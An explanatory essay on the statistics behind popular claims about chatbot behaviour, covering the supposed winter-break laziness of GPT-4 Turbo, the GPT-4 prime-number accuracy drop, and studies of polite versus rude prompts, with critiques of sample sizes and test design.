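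Arawjo also argued that a t-test could not be used to compare the mean lengths, because a Shapiro–Wilk test showed that the lengths were not normally distributed. This objection is weak for samples as large as Lynch's. The t-test requires the averages to be approximately normally distributed, and averages of 477 replies usually are, even when individual lengths are quite skewed. With hundreds of replies, the Shapiro–Wilk test also detects departures from normality too small to matter.

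Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and again found no difference. The check was sensible, but changing the test does not make up for a smaller sample. Running the same test on Lynch's 954 replies would have shown whether Lynch's result depended on the t-test.

Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". It was small, at 5% of the reply length, but random decoding would almost never produce a gap that large between two sets of 477 replies if the two prompts had the same average length. Chance is a better explanation for why these two particular prompts had different averages.

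### One pair of dates

Lynch wrote that he had used "the same exact prompt" throughout, and Arawjo tried to reproduce that comparison. Neither varied the coding task or the way the system prompt gave the date. The sample size was therefore one task and one pair of months for a claim about how GPT-4 Turbo behaves in winter. More replies to the same prompts would not have shown whether December shortens answers in general or whether this task got longer answers with this May prompt.

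The same 954 calls could have tested the general claim much better. Lynch could have used 477 different tasks and collected two replies to each, one under a May date and one under a December date. He could also have varied the day and the date format. To separate a winter effect from an effect of the word "December", he would also have needed to test other months.

Later experiments suggest that almost any two dates can produce different lengths. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models the same questions under nine dates from 2024 to 2026, with greedy decoding. Between two dates, the length of an individual answer changed by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. Single greedy answers can change a lot in length even if the average over many sampled answers hardly changes. Still, a holiday effect is not needed to explain a 5% difference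 between two dates.

The dates with the largest effects also differed between models. For the Llama models, the month mattered most, and January dates changed the smaller model's output five times as much as its median date did. For Mistral and gpt-oss, the year mattered most. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested every date in 2024 and found a median correlation of 0.02 between date and accuracy across 27 combinations of model and test. This rules out a steady decline through the year that all models share, but it is a poor test for a slump confined to December, and it does not measure response length.

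Users who noticed shorter replies were comparing different days, so a change in the service could also explain the difference. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day for about a month. On six days in September, the model reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0. On the one day in that period when it reported the usual cutoff, comment length returned to normal. Comments were also longer on some other days, so the cutoff does not explain all the variation. Lynch avoided this problem by changing the date in the prompt rather than waiting until after December.

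### The prime numbers

A more damaging claim had spread in July 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1. In one task, they asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

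The paper's percentages came from 500 different numbers, and 17077 was only an example. Some coverage, however, made the experiment sound like pseudoreplication. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem*, wrote that GPT-4 had recognised 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked.

The main problem with the test was that all 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested both versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always called these prime too, while the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-4 had apparently changed its usual guess from "prime" to "composite", which looks like a collapse in ability on a test made up only of primes.

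Testing more primes would not have revealed this. The standard error of the March score was already 0.7 points, and 50,000 primes would have reduced it to 0.07. However many primes were tested, a program that always prints "prime" would score 100% and one that always prints "composite" would score zero.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their own test. The table works out GPT-4's accuracy on each kind of number from the counts they published:

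| Numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two groups sampled differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of these end in an even digit or a 5, so a model could get 67% right, close to the March version's 70.4%, by calling those numbers composite and the rest prime. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a prime factor below 30, which leaves only about 5% of the composites in that range.

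Whether GPT-4 became worse at recognising primes therefore depends on the target population of numbers. Accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on ordinary numbers in this range, half of them prime, but both versions did little better than guessing when primes were mixed with composites that have no small factors. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the original test showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, but their verdict of "equally awful" applies only to the hard numbers they chose.

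The revised paper also suggests why the behaviour changed. In June, GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%. The same pattern appeared in a task whose correct answers were not all the same, which was to count the "happy numbers", defined by a rule about adding the squares of digits, in a given interval. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it.

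A third result did not hold up because of how the replies were scored. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the testing site could not run code with those marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

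Chen and colleagues did use repeat runs well in one test, to measure how much of the change in GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions was random. The answers differed between the March and June versions in about 27% of cases. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed in only 2.8% of cases for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the change came from the update.

The correction reached fewer people than the claim. Fortune (2024) was still reporting a fall from about 97% to under 3% in February 2024, months after Chen and colleagues had published the results for composite numbers.

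### Tips and other tricks

Users soon shared tricks for making the model less lazy. CIO Dive mentions one user who got longer responses by promising the model a tip. Semafor stated as fact that ChatGPT works better if users tell it to take a breath or say they have no hands.

The tipping claim has the same weakness as the winter break claim, because one sentence cannot represent all offers of money. A researcher would have to vary the amount and wording of the offer, and compare these offers with added sentences of similar length that do not mention money. She would also need to score the quality of the replies, since a longer reply may just contain more padding.

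### "Please" and "I order you"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested politeness with far more repetition than most such studies. They ran each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per condition on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, which produced 158,400 replies. One of the four conditions began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". None of the prompts contained a tip or a threat.

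Tone had large effects on individual questions. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the two openings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These differences largely cancelled out over the whole test, which is typical of an interaction between templates and items.

These single-question results need some caution because Meincke and colleagues picked the 20 largest differences out of 198, although most of those are too large for this selection to explain. Their tests also treat the 100 runs as independent, but at temperature zero some of the difference could come from how busy the server was when each condition ran.

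For the average effect, the researchers correctly compared results across questions. They counted a question as correct if the model got it right in at least 51 of 100 runs:

| Model | Better opening | Lead | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "I order you" | 4.0 points | 0 to 8.1 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o mini | "Please" | 6.6 points | 2.0 to 11.1 | 0.006 |

Their conclusion that the differences became negligible once they combined all the questions is too strong. The interval for GPT-4o still allows a lead of 8 points, and the minimum detectable effect was about 6 points. The result for GPT-4o mini would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons between these two openings, but not for all 36 comparisons in the study. A hundred runs per prompt measured each question very precisely but did not reduce the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

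The instruction about answer format had a clearer effect, but only on consistency. When Meincke and colleagues removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, while the share it got right in most runs hardly changed.

### Whether rudeness helps

Earlier work had suggested that rude prompts harm performance. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) tested eight levels of politeness, from "Could you please" to an insult, with one English template per level. GPT-4's accuracy was 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest. The lowest and highest scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came from two neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale. A range of 5 points across eight templates suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is normal for wording changes unrelated to politeness.

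In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for "very polite" prompts to 84.8% for "very rude" ones, which included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They found significant differences between eight of the ten pairs of tones.

The whole effect amounts to two questions out of 50. The p-values are small because Dobariya and Kumar ran their t-tests on the ten total scores for each tone, which treated repeat runs as the observations even though they were almost identical. All ten scores for "very polite", for example, lay between 80% and 82%, a difference of one question. The tests show that GPT-4o would probably do slightly better again on these 50 questions with these insults, but not that it would do better on other questions.

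If rudeness corrected two answers and spoiled none, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.5. With a flip probability of 10%, 50 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The answer key is also uncertain because ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers. Two mistakes in the key could account for the entire effect.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* by testing three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) on 1,446 questions in six subjects. They also ran every prompt ten times, but averaged the runs for each question before making paired comparisons across questions. Rude prompts usually did slightly worse than neutral or very polite ones. The difference was significant only for the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers pooled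 the subjects within each field.

Even the significant results are weak evidence of an effect in particular subjects. Three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones make 54 comparisons, so two or three would be significant by chance if tone had no effect. The pooled results are more informative. With a flip probability of 10%, a test on the 1,015 humanities questions could detect a difference of about 3 points, so it should have detected a 4-point advantage for rudeness.

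This does not strictly refute Dobariya and Kumar, because Cai and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and the effect may depend on the model. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4o did 4 points better with the order than with "please", the same gap that Dobariya and Kumar found between their extremes. GPT-4o mini did better with "please", both there and in the follow-up. The difference between the two models could be real or a coincidence among small effects.

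More questions would help settle that, but the follow-up used only one polite sentence and one insult, both taken from the original study. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) uses a wider range of prompts, in several languages, and also examines whether politeness earlier in a conversation affects later replies. To separate the effect of politeness from that of particular wording in any one language, a researcher would need many polite and many rude sentences of similar length, spread across many questions.
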